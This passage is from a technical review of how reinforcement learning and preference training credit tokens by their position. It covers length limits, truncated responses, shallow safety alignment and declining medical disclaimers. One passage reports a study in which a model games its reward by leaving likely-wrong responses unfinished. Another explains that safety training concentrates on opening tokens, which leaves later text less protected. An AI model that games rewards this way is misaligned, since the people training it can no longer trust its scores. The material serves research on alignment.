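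Such punishment can lower accuracy. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) pairs a long response with an edited version that stops reasoning once the solution is ready. Normally, the method does not apply the long version's negative score to the opening that the two versions share. When the researchers removed this protection, the model shortened its early reasoning the most, and its accuracy later fell. The long responses in this experiment were finished, but a negative score can penalize the opening of an unfinished response in the same way.

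Overlong filtering leaves a truncated response out of the loss entirely, so none of its tokens are reinforced or penalized, whether they were useful or not. Its reward of zero can still count toward the group's mean and standard deviation, in which case the two correct responses have an advantage of 1 and the wrong one −1. If the zero is excluded, these advantages become about 0.71 and −1.41.

*DAPO* also has a gradual penalty, which begins before the limit. Correct responses score 1 and wrong ones −1. For a response of $T$ tokens between 16,384 and the limit of 20,480, training adds

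$$-\frac{T - 16{,}384}{4{,}096}$$

A correct response of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5 instead of 1, and the lower score applies to all its tokens, including the first 16,384. In this range, a 400-token check of the answer lowers the score by about 0.1, so it raises the expected score only if it makes a correct answer more likely by at least about five percentage points. A caveat that the checker ignores lowers the score less because it is shorter, but it can't raise the score.

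### Punishing or sparing unfinished responses

In *DAPO*'s experiments, adding overlong filtering to plain GRPO raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 30% to 36%. The gradual penalty later raised it from 38% to 41%. Each change was added on top of the earlier ones, so the gains might differ if the order were different.

He and colleagues reached a different conclusion with a 7-billion-parameter model that already wrote long solutions. Under a limit of 8,000 tokens, about 40% of its responses were unfinished at first. They explain the effect of scoring these as zero with an identity:

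$$\text{expected score} = P(\text{finished}) \times \text{accuracy of finished responses}$$

The model can raise its score by answering better or just by finishing more often. If it finishes 60% of its responses and half of those are right, it scores 30%. If it finishes 90% and only 40% of those are right, it scores 36%. In the first 100 training steps, the score rose mainly because more responses finished, while the accuracy of finished responses fell sharply. That accuracy could fall without any answer getting worse, because finished responses came to include more of those that would previously have hit the length limit, probably on harder problems. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model was learning to answer too early.

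He and colleagues then compared the zero score with both forms of filtering. When unfinished responses didn't count toward the mean either, the accuracy of finished responses rose, but a larger share of responses went unfinished and overall training accuracy fell. They call this a form of reward hacking, because a model that is likely to be wrong can avoid a penalty by never finishing. When unfinished responses still counted toward the mean, the results fell between those of the other two methods.

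With a limit of 32,000 tokens at test time, all three models had the same accuracy on AIME 2024. Scoring unfinished responses as zero also made responses shorter. In the main training run, which used this rule, average length fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 at comparable accuracy. Later stages with higher limits increased both length and accuracy, so punishing unfinished responses early in training did no lasting damage on these problems.

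The best way to treat unfinished responses seems to depend on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared filtering them out with punishing them at four limits, each time starting both runs from the same model. At 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of responses were unfinished at first, filtering clearly helped. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, the punished model scored 1.2 points higher on AIME 2024 and 2.9 points higher on one version of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. It stayed ahead when both models could write up to 64,000 tokens at test time, so its shorter responses did not make it worse at using extra space.

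*Part I* suggests that the effect of filtering depends on what the unfinished responses contain. Filtering helped Qwen3 8B at a limit of 8,000 tokens, where it removed many responses with sound but long reasoning. It helped little at 20,000, because many of the unfinished responses were repeating themselves and would probably never have ended. Some continued after giving the right answer, and the checker still marked them correct.

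Filtering can also affect whether a model learns to stop. In the instruction-tuned model, the share of unfinished responses stuck in repetition grew during ordinary training, but filtering reduced it and kept it low. *Part I* suggests that penalizing unfinished text as if it were a completed wrong answer makes the model less able to tell the two apart and to judge when to end a response.

### Continuing unfinished responses later

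Training can also pause an unfinished response and continue it later. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), also from ByteDance Seed, generates up to 8,000 tokens of each response, updates the model, and continues the unfinished responses in the next round, up to a total of 24,000 tokens. The final answer to a long problem is therefore still written, scored and trained on, but in a later round.

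The method must compute advantages before the response has a score, so it uses the value function's predictions and assumes that the prediction just after the cut equals the one just before it. This makes the last $\delta$ in the advantage formula zero. Because λ = 0.95 gives distant changes in the prediction almost no weight, the missing future hardly affects tokens far from the cut. Tokens just before the cut have the least reliable advantages, and the method can leave some of them out of the update. Since each round trains the language model only on newly generated tokens, the model is apparently never trained on the omitted ones. These tokens lie at the cuts between rounds rather than at the end of the finished response.

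As in VC-PPO, the value function learns from the actual scores of complete responses. This matters more here because the advantages at a cut contain no real reward.

*Partial advantage estimator for proximal policy optimization* (2023) had already discarded the advantage estimates nearest the point where a response was cut off. The later *T2SPO* (2026) also uses a predicted value after a cutoff, and uses zero only after a true ending. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* reached 62% on AIME 2024, compared with 60% for *VAPO*, and took 60% less time than ordinary PPO with a comparable result. So a short generation window need not reduce accuracy if the model eventually finishes the response.

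### The limit as a length penalty

A fixed limit on response length can affect how long responses are even when the reward doesn't depend on length. Yeo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Math 7B with a limit of 16,000 tokens and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Both models wrote longer and longer solutions until many reached the limit, and accuracy fell. The share of unfinished responses then leveled off below 100%. The researchers took this as a sign that the limit was pushing lengths back down. This doesn't require an explicit penalty, because an unfinished response scores zero and subtracting the average reward makes its advantage negative.

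Yeo and colleagues also trained the Llama model with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens on the same number of samples, using their length-dependent reward and the repetition penalty. The model with a limit of 8,000 did better than the one with 4,000, as expected, but also better than the one with 16,000. They suggest that a model needs more training to make use of a higher limit. However, their reward depends on both the limit and the response's length, so changing the limit also changed the reward for a response of a given length.

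Other results also suggest that training with a low limit for a while can be useful. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, training with an 8,000-token limit lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.4% to 44.6%. Continuing with a 16,000-token limit then raised it to 56.7%, compared with 51.8% for a model that skipped the first stage. The researchers think the low limit taught the model to compress its reasoning. In *R-Horizon* (2025), raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens made responses much longer without substantially improving accuracy.

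A short length limit may lead the model to stop trying new approaches. *FastCuRL* (2025) measured entropy, the uncertainty in a model's choice of tokens, at six length limits. Entropy fell rapidly to a low level at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 tokens but stayed stable at 16,000 and above. A model with little uncertainty left explores few new approaches, including ones that need more tokens.

### Long problems and early answers

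Whether a limit hurts depends on which responses it removes. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted solutions to MATH problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% for moderately short solutions and was 44.4% for the longest tenth. For a thinking version of Qwen3 30B, the longest tenth were still 84.4% correct, only a few points below its best group. A limit that cut off the longest tenth would remove mostly failures from the first model and mostly successes from the second. (Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so the pattern doesn't mean that length itself caused the failures.)

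*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found a similar threshold by discarding finished AIME solutions that exceeded a given length. A cutoff of 12,000 words slightly improved results, but accuracy collapsed at 5,000 words and fell even further at 2,000. This only filtered existing solutions, whereas a model trained under a limit can learn to write shorter ones. *PAEC* (2026) reported this adaptation under a limit of 3,072 tokens, with about a tenth of responses unfinished at first and fewer later. The paper acknowledges that a higher limit might help models that need longer reasoning, but leaves testing this to future work.

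Very short reasoning can reduce accuracy. In an experiment in *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026), overtraining on easy questions led a model that answers questions about images to reason in a nearly fixed template of about 10 tokens. Its accuracy fell by 12.2 points on reasoning tasks, where it had previously used 416 tokens on average, but by only 2.6 points on perception tasks. The experiment shows the damage from answering too early, but not that length limits cause it.

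The closest thing to a test of forced stopping is in the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), which describes attempts to teach a model to end its reasoning after 20,000 tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning cut off at that point raised the share of responses that ran too long on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, from 18.2% to 49.6%. The developers also tried training only on the marker that ends the reasoning, so that the model would learn to stop without imitating the long text before it. Benchmark scores still fell with a 20,000-token limit, and the developers chose 30,000 for the final model.

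Removing long examples can work better than cutting them off. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) dropped all fine-tuning examples above 16,000 tokens. Accuracy on HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 78.3% to 82.5%, and accuracy on a second test hardly changed. Unlike truncated preference data, the remaining examples kept their endings, so the model still trained on solutions that ran through to the answer.

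## Why later tokens can receive little credit even under equal weights

Training can have little effect on late tokens even without decay, truncation, discounting or a length limit. The best-known evidence comes from safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, June 2024) reported that safety-trained models differ from their base models, the versions without such training, mainly in the first few tokens of a response. (This is a different group from the Qi and colleagues who truncated preference data.) Other researchers have since taken similar measurements on newer models and proposed several explanations.

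### How an opening settles a refusal

Qi and colleagues compared the base models Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their safety-trained chat versions. Using 330 harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer, they measured the KL divergence between the base and chat models at every token of the answers. In both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. The researchers acknowledge that others had recently noticed similar patterns, and Shao and colleagues later based D2PO partly on the same observation.

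The researchers explain the pattern as a shortcut. Safety training can achieve a lot just by making a refusal opening likely, because the base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun. The base Llama model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made its responses begin with "I cannot", the figure fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. For Gemma the three figures were 85.4%, 8.7% and 1.0%. The chat models did rely on stock openings. The Llama chat model's responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

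The choice of text probably exaggerates the decline in KL divergence, because a safety-trained model would almost never write these compliant answers. At the first token, the two models' predictions differ on whether to answer at all. Twenty tokens later, both models are continuing the same half-finished sentence, which rules out most alternatives. Some decline is therefore likely on such text, regardless of how training changed the model.

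### Measurements on newer models

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found the same decline in Llama 3.1 8B. The KL divergence fell from about 1.8 at the first tokens to about 0.5 within 20 tokens.

An early peak can also appear without any safety training. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 0.6B with a copy that was given a safety instruction, using 500 responses the original model had written to harmful requests. The divergence between the two spiked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. Both models had the same parameters, so gradients cannot explain this peak. It occurs early because an instruction to refuse matters most at the point where a response either refuses or complies.

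DPO can also affect late positions. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied DPO to versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B that lacked safety training, then measured how much less likely the tokens of 200 unsafe responses had become. Between positions 20 and 100, ordinary DPO lowered each token's log-probability by 3.3 on average, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely.

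The same loss had a stronger effect when the researchers trained in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones, and updated the reference model between stages. The average reduction between positions 20 and 100 grew by a factor of 2.7, to 9.0, and the reduction summed over the first 128 tokens grew by a factor of about 3. Because these factors are similar, training apparently became stronger along the whole response without shifting toward its end, though the researchers describe the change as deeper alignment.

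The divergence between a model's aligned and unaligned versions can also peak later in the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before deciding whether to answer. Its divergence is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and gradually vanishes afterwards. This suggests that the divergence is concentrated around the decision, which comes first in an ordinary refusal.

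### The expected score, one token at a time

The covariance formula that Young derived in March 2026 gives a mathematical reason why later tokens can receive little credit even under equal weights. Let $R$ be the score of a finished response, and let $h_t$ be the expected final score over all the ways the model might continue from the first $t$ tokens. Then $h_0$ is the model's average score on the prompt, and $h_T$ is the actual score, $R$.

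Each token changes the expectation by

$$\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$$

Averaged over the tokens that the model might choose at position $t$, this change is zero, because $h_{t-1}$ already takes all those choices into account. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The changes add up to the final score:

$$R = h_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t$$

The policy gradient multiplies this score by the gradient of every token's log-probability. For the token at position $t$, nearly all the resulting terms average out to zero. Earlier changes are already fixed when the model chooses token $t$, and the gradient of the log-probability averages zero over the possible choices, since making one token likelier makes others less likely. Later changes average zero whichever token the model chose. Only the change at position $t$ itself remains, which gives the covariance:

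$$G_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\big]$$

Suppose the first $k$ tokens determine the score. Then the expectation $h_t$ stops changing after position $k$, so the covariance is zero at every later position. Young calls the smallest such $k$ the harm horizon. Tokens beyond it contribute nothing to the expected gradient, even though the objective gives them the same weight as the rest.

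Few real scores are settled so completely. In the Llama experiment by Qi and colleagues, the words "I cannot" lowered the expected harm from 0.69 to 0.16, and the longer opening lowered it to 0.02. The first few tokens settled most of the outcome, but not all of it. For such cases, Young proves a weaker result, that the gradient at position $t$ is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$, where $I_t = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2]$ is the average squared change in the expected score. The proof assumes a limit on how sensitive the token probabilities are to the parameters. The values of $I_t$ add up to the variance of the final score, so if the opening accounts for most of the variance, little is left for the later tokens, which limits their gradients.

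### A valuable opening and a cheap caveat

The answer about the sprained ankle makes the difference concrete. Suppose the model chooses a good opening over a poor one with probability 0.3, and the good opening raises the expected score by 0.6. Near the end, it includes the caveat about ibuprofen with the same probability of 0.3, but this raises the score by only 0.02. The gradients with respect to the log-odds, again $p(1-p)$ times the difference in expected score, are:

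$$\text{opening: } 0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.126$$

$$\text{caveat: } 0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.02 = 0.0042$$

The caveat's gradient is thirty times smaller, even without a discount or position weight. If the caveat came first and the valuable choice last, the two numbers would be swapped.

Young also studies the optimum of an objective equal to λ times the expected score minus the KL divergence from the base model. When λ is small and each position has its own parameters, the divergence at position $t$ grows no faster than $\lambda^2 I_t$. In this example, if the two choices are independent, the exact optimum for any λ adds λ times the difference in score to the log-odds of each choice. At λ = 10, the good opening becomes 99% likely, while the caveat rises only from 30% to 34%. Longer training wouldn't make the caveat more likely, because these probabilities are already optimal for that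 objective.

### Text that follows from its beginning

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (June 2026) attributes small gradients on later tokens to autoregressive consistency, a language model's tendency to continue a response in the way it started. In a refusal, the base model gives the first tokens low probability, but once they are in place, it already gives the rest high probability. Training can't raise that probability much further, so the later tokens receive small gradients.

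The proof assumes that after some position the base model gives each token in the training response a probability above $1-\epsilon$. The gradient of such a token's log-probability is then smaller than

$$C\,\frac{\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $C$ limits how strongly the parameters affect the model's raw outputs, the numbers that it converts into probabilities. At a probability of 99.5%, the bound is about $0.1C$. For both imitation and DPO, the result extends to many updates, because late tokens that start out nearly certain stay nearly certain if the updates are small enough.

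The measured probabilities are well below what this assumption requires. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were tested on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and the probabilities they gave to the next token rose sharply after the first positions. The paper describes probabilities around 0.5 as high for open-ended text and presents the result as support for a softer version of the assumption. But at a probability of 0.5 the bound is $2C$, which does not guarantee that late gradients are small.

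For a token with probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own raw output is $1-p$. At $p = 0.5$, this is half of what a token with probability near zero would receive. Predictability at that level therefore weakens the training signal for late tokens but doesn't eliminate it.

To cover many updates, the theorem also requires a learning rate that shrinks as the number of updates grows, which caps the total distance the parameters can move. The conclusion that late predictions stay close to the base model's therefore comes partly from assuming that the whole model doesn't move far.

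This mechanism should also affect a caveat less than the rest of a refusal, because a caveat starts new content that is harder to predict from the preceding text. In the ankle answer, the first 370 tokens don't make it certain that a warning about blood thinners comes next. If the model gives the first token of the warning a probability of 0.1, training it to imitate a response that contains the warning produces a gradient of 0.9 on that token's raw output, whether the token is at position 371 or position 1. The rest of the warning is easier to predict and needs less training.

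Under Young's theorem, however, the same token gets almost no expected gradient if the caveat hardly raises the score, no matter how uncertain the model is about writing it. A model can therefore learn a caveat from examples that contain it but learn almost nothing about it from reinforcement learning.

### The claim that gradients decay along the response

Bach and colleagues argue more generally that training a language model to predict one token after another concentrates gradients on early positions, whatever the text is about. They give two reasons. Later tokens depend on a longer context, which supposedly dilutes their gradient as it passes through attention. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the parts of the model that process them receive gradients from many terms in the loss, whereas a late token contributes only its own term.

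Neither reason is convincing as it stands. The loss at token 400 passes through the same number of layers as the loss at token 1, so a longer context doesn't by itself lengthen the path to the parameters. Attention could still dilute the gradient, but this would have to be measured. Early tokens do influence later predictions, but the resulting gradients mostly train the model to use the opening when it predicts what follows. They don't train it to choose a particular opening, because the training text has already fixed that.

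The paper defines the size of the gradient at each position but doesn't report it. Instead, it reports the decline in KL divergence and the number of "base-favored tokens", which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. That number fell from 45 at the first positions to 35 after position 15 for harmful requests, and from 30 to 25 for harmless ones. The most common of these tokens were formatting, punctuation and an end-of-turn marker.

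Bach and colleagues interpret base-favored tokens as signs of incomplete learning. However, token probabilities add up to 1, so whenever training makes one token likelier, the base model must favor some other token. Base-favored tokens therefore appear wherever training has changed the model, even where it has worked perfectly. The counts were also highest at the beginning, where the researchers argue that the training signal was strongest. And the comparison used the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so some differences may come from the version change. Penalizing these tokens did make the model safer, but that doesn't show that incomplete learning caused them.

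Qi and colleagues measured gradients directly when they fine-tuned an already safe Llama 2 chat model. The first few tokens had much higher loss and much larger gradients than later ones. The model gave these early tokens low probability, so the result fits the explanation based on predictability and doesn't require gradients to decay with position itself.

### Noise in single updates

The zero in Young's result is an average over all the responses a model might write. A single GRPO update still changes the probabilities of tokens beyond the horizon, just as it does for filler tokens.

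The two-choice example shows how much this noise matters. Suppose the advantage is the score minus its average, and the opening and the caveat are again independent. The average push on the caveat is then 0.0042, but its standard deviation across responses is about 0.126, nearly all of it caused by the opening. It takes about 900 responses for the average push on the caveat to be as large as its standard error, while one response is enough for the opening.

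A perfect value function would remove most of this noise, since it would credit the caveat only with the change in score the caveat caused. The average push would still be 0.0042. PPO could therefore learn about the caveat from fewer responses than GRPO, if its value function could detect a difference of 0.02.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's scores may let the model learn content near the end of a response that adds little to the score, such as the caveat, later in training. While openings still vary, that standard deviation is about 0.275 in a large group, and the average push on the caveat after the division is about 0.015. Once the model always opens well, only the caveat makes scores differ. The standard deviation then drops to about 0.009 and the average push on the caveat rises to 0.46, as strong as the push on the opening was at the start. This rise requires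 a very consistent scorer. If a reward model's errors vary by much more than 0.02 between responses, they dominate the standard deviation and the push on the caveat stays small.

### One set of parameters for all positions

The model's behavior at a position can change even when the gradient there is zero, because these models are transformers, which use the same parameters at every position. An update that improves openings therefore also changes what the model predicts at token 371. Young accounts for this in an appendix, noting that the KL divergence beyond the harm horizon can be well above zero because gradients from earlier positions moved the parameters.

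Young calls these changes incidental and proves that they are uncorrelated with the expected harm, because the score is already fixed at that point and a constant can't correlate with anything. Readers may still care about the changes. Training toward careful openings might make caveats more common, and training toward brisk ones might make them rarer, even if the scorer ignores caveats. In *Anti-Length Shift*, responses similarly grew longer even on questions that gave GRPO no training signal.

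Shared parameters also make KL measurements harder to interpret. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that a reasoning model trained for safety with verifiable rewards had high divergence from its base model throughout its responses to safety prompts, and low divergence on general prompts. Training may have taught the model to keep its reasoning safe throughout, but the high divergence could also be partly a side effect of changes learned elsewhere in the response. To tell these explanations apart, Young suggests measuring, at each position, both the divergence and how likely the model is to turn back toward a safe response.

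### When the ending decides the score

The harm horizon depends on the task and the scorer, and in mathematics it can lie far into the response. In the restarts by Ji and colleagues, the first four tokens determined almost nothing about the final score, so the expected score had to change later. The gradient can be large wherever that change occurs.

The same applies to a caveat if it strongly affects the score. If its value in the two-choice example rises from 0.02 to 0.6, its gradient becomes 0.126, equal to that of the opening. The score has to change noticeably when only the ending changes, which isn't guaranteed even when the scorer reads the whole response, as reward models normally do.

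The theorem also assumes that the model trains on its own responses. For these, the gradients of a late token's log-probability average to zero when the score doesn't depend on that token. They may not average to zero in DPO, which often uses fixed pairs that other models or people wrote. If the preferred responses in such a dataset usually end with a caveat and the model rarely writes one, DPO will generally make the caveat more likely, even if the labelers chose those responses for their openings. This may partly explain why Kumar and colleagues found substantial changes far into unsafe responses. Young's conclusion that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however good the optimization, is therefore too broad to cover DPO as developers often use it.

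### A defect or an optimal response

Qi and colleagues regard the early concentration as a weakness of current training. Young argues that it is optimal for the objective and that better optimization can't remove it. They mostly differ in which responses they count. Reinforcement learning averages over the responses the model writes. If the model nearly always opens with a refusal, its behavior after any other opening hardly affects this average, so training does little to improve it. Human-written examples don't make up for this because, as Qi and colleagues point out, people rarely write an answer that starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. The safety risk is that a model may behave badly whenever a response departs from its usual opening.

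Fu and colleagues favor changing only a few tokens because, they argue, imitating complete refusals spreads the training signal over the whole response and disturbs the model's general reasoning. Their method trains most strongly where the model's predictions differ from those of a copy given a safety instruction, which is mainly near the beginning of the response. They report a better balance between safety and reasoning than with imitation on all five models they tested. Their account of imitation is hard to reconcile with *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, which predicts that imitation barely trains late tokens. Measuring gradients by position during safety training could settle the disagreement, but both papers rely on differences in token probabilities.

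A model may also have the information it needs to correct itself late in a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state separates harmful from harmless responses more clearly as the response goes on. The signal is clearest when researchers insert the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and much weaker at the response's ordinary tokens. If the internal state contains this signal but the output doesn't reflect it, the concentration of safety behavior in early tokens seems to come more from incomplete training than from a limit on the model's abilities.

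For a caveat, whether the result is "optimal" depends on what the 0.02 represents. Suppose one reader in thirty takes blood thinners, and the warning is worth 0.6 to that reader and nothing to the others. Its average value is then 0.02. An objective that averages over readers gives the warning a thirtieth of the opening's gradient, which is correct for maximizing that average. A developer who wants every reader to be safe would consider this a defect and would have to change the score to fix it.

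## What is known about caveats, conclusions, corrections and final answers

If training gives too little weight to the ends of responses, models should write worse endings. Researchers have measured caveats, conclusions, corrections and final answers, though usually to answer other questions. Experiments with D2PO, discounting and truncated responses compared the accuracy of final answers under different position weights. None of the studies discussed here made that comparison for caveats, conclusions or corrections.

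### Caveats

A caveat doesn't have to come at the end of a response. "I'm not a doctor, but" comes at the start, and the warning about blood thinners in the ankle answer could go right after the ibuprofen dose. The two most detailed counts of medical caveats record whether a response has one, but not where it appears.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested models that five developers had released between 2022 and 2025. In early 2025, they sent the models 500 questions based on common health searches. Models that accept images also received 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions. They sent every prompt three times and searched the responses for explicit disclaimers, such as a statement that the model isn't qualified to give medical advice. Models from 2022 included a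 disclaimer in 26.3% of their answers to the health questions, compared with 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

These averages depend heavily on which models they include. The only model from 2022 was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and most of the 2024 average comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had a rate of 57.2%. On images, the reported average fell from 19.6% for 2023 to 1.05% for 2025. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four image models from 2025, added disclaimers to 26% to 69% of its responses, depending on the type of image, so a simple average for that year would be about 10%. Successive versions of GPT-4o are better evidence of a real decline because they belong to one product line. On mammograms, the May 2024 version included disclaimers 11.7% of the time, the August version 1.7%, and the November version never.

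Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. They would find no disclaimer in the ankle answer, because its caveat doesn't mention the model's limits. Their figures are therefore weak evidence about caveats of this kind.

*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) used a broader definition of a disclaimer and got a very different result. The study sent 227 real patient queries to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025, and rated each response on a five-level scale, from no disclaimer to urgent advice to see a professional. Of the 908 responses, 97% advised seeing a professional, at least if symptoms continued or got worse. Grok 3's responses included an explicit or urgent referral 89% of the time, whereas Sharma and colleagues had found no disclaimers in its answers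 to medical questions. The two results can both be right, because a response can recommend seeing a doctor without stating that the model isn't a doctor. The queries also differed, because Reis and colleagues kept only those from people with undiagnosed symptoms who hadn't yet seen anyone about them, and such people often need a referral.

All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent cases. Within each model, longer responses had only slightly weaker caveats, with correlations between −0.02 and −0.20. Grok 3 averaged 785 words per response and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 215, yet they gave explicit or urgent referrals equally often. Long answers therefore don't routinely lose this kind of caveat. However, the ratings clustered near the top of the scale, so there was little variation to correlate with length.

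Other counts vary widely with the task. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of low back pain, 82.8% of responses to text questions had a disclaimer, compared with 28% for questions with images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's responses to questions about children's hip X-rays. On chest X-rays, Sharma and colleagues found rates as low as 1% to 2% for OpenAI's models from late 2024. Prompts and model versions probably matter as much as the year.

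Sharma and colleagues could not determine why disclaimers declined, because developers don't publish how their safety features work. Several possible causes don't involve position weights. Developers can train models to include disclaimers or to omit them. Anthropic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits as an AI on medical questions. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, O'Donnell quotes an MIT researcher who suggests that companies may drop disclaimers to win more trust and users. According to *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, services for patients typically put disclaimers in the interface instead of in every response. More accurate models also had fewer disclaimers on images (a correlation of −0.64), although accuracy and release date are hard to separate.

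Any of these causes could remove a disclaimer from the beginning of a response as easily as from the end, whereas a decaying position weight should mainly affect the end. Knowing where the disclaimers appeared would therefore help distinguish the explanations. D2PO is also an unlikely cause because it appeared in 2025, after most of the measured decline.

### Conclusions

Conclusions normally come last. Researchers have mostly measured the accuracy of the last part of a text, whether or not that part contains a conclusion.

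Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models summarize documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They broke each summary into single factual claims and used another model to score how well the source supported each one, from 0 to 1. They divided each summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each part. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's long summaries of 8,000-token documents, the averages from first part to last were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. Across eight document lengths, the last part of this model's summaries scored between 0.033 and 0.118 below the average of the first four. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini showed a similar decline, and the decline was steeper in long summaries than in short ones.

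Mistral 7B was the exception. Its last part was on average less than one point worse than the rest, and for several document lengths it was slightly better. Models of this type and size therefore do not always decline toward the end. The four models' training differed in too many ways for this comparison to show what made Mistral more reliable.

The scoring method may penalize conclusions in particular. It compares each claim with one passage of the source at a time and keeps the best match, so a sound statement that draws on several passages can score low. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because human-written summaries of news articles scored lower in the middle and recovered at the end, while Llama's fell below 0.6 in their final segment.

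Yang and colleagues suggest that a model attends more to its own text and less to the source as it writes. The final sentence of Llama's summaries received nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle sentence, while Mistral's attention was about even across the three. This is only a correlation, but it agrees with a comparison of four possible remedies on 7,000-token documents. The table gives the scores out of 100.

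| Method | First four parts | Last part | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.3 | 64 | 10.3 |
| Summarizing in chunks, then merging | 77.0 | 75 | 2.0 |
| Sparse attention | 76.0 | 69 | 7.0 |
| Llama fine-tuned on long outputs, then trained with DPO | 76.5 | 70 | 6.5 |
| Decoding that favors the source | 79.8 | 64 | 15.8 |

Summarizing the document in chunks nearly removed the drop without any change in training, which suggests that generating long text is a major cause. A model asked for 1,400 to 1,750 words may also run out of important facts and start to pad. Chunking would reduce this problem because each chunk supplies its own material.

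The fine-tuned model is the only one in the table with different training, and its ending was somewhat better than Llama's. But its fourth part scored only 63, so some of the weakness had moved from the ending to the part before it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of position weights, because this model's training data differed too.

Models that describe images have the same problem. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) tested three of them on 500 pictures and found that later parts of a description more often mentioned objects that weren't in the picture. It proposes that context, and not length alone, causes the errors, based on experiments that altered the image or the text before a given point. As with the summaries, this explanation concerns generation. Neither study compared versions of one model that differ only in how they were trained,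 which would be needed to isolate the effect of training.

### Corrections

A correction can come anywhere after the mistake. In long mathematical reasoning, it often comes between the model's first answer and its final one, while the model is checking its work or trying another method.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often the text after a model's first answer changes that answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests and had a language model mark every place where a solution stated a possible answer. They call the text between two such places a reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

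These percentages understate how useful corrections are. The 2% is a share of all reflections, including the many that follow an answer that is already right. To measure how much the later text helps, Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to stop Qwen3 8B when it reached its first answer.

| Test | Accuracy, full reasoning (%) | Accuracy, stopped at first answer (%) | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
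| Math500 | 97.4 | 94.4 | 49.4 |
| AMC | 93.0 | 90.0 | 36.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 82.1 | 77.9 | 28.7 |
| Olympiad Bench | 80.2 | 76.9 | 28.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8 | 65.0 | 23.2 |

The largest loss in points was on AIME 2025. On Math500, stopping early more than doubled the share of wrong answers, from 2.6% to 5.6%. Some of the loss may come from the detector stopping the model before it had really answered. A second small model predicted from the question whether reflection would help and, if so, let Qwen3 continue to its third answer. This reduced the average loss from 3.8 points to 2.9, but it also reduced the share of tokens saved from 29.9% to 24.5%.

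Kang and colleagues also tested how training on the later parts of solutions affects a model. They took correct solutions written by stronger models, cut them at the first, second or a later answer, up to the sixth, and had the original model write a final answer from there. Each of the six training sets had 28 million tokens, so the set with the shortest solutions covered about twice as many questions as the set with the longest. Averaged over two student models, accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on solutions cut at the sixth answer than after training on solutions cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and better corrections for only 0.3.

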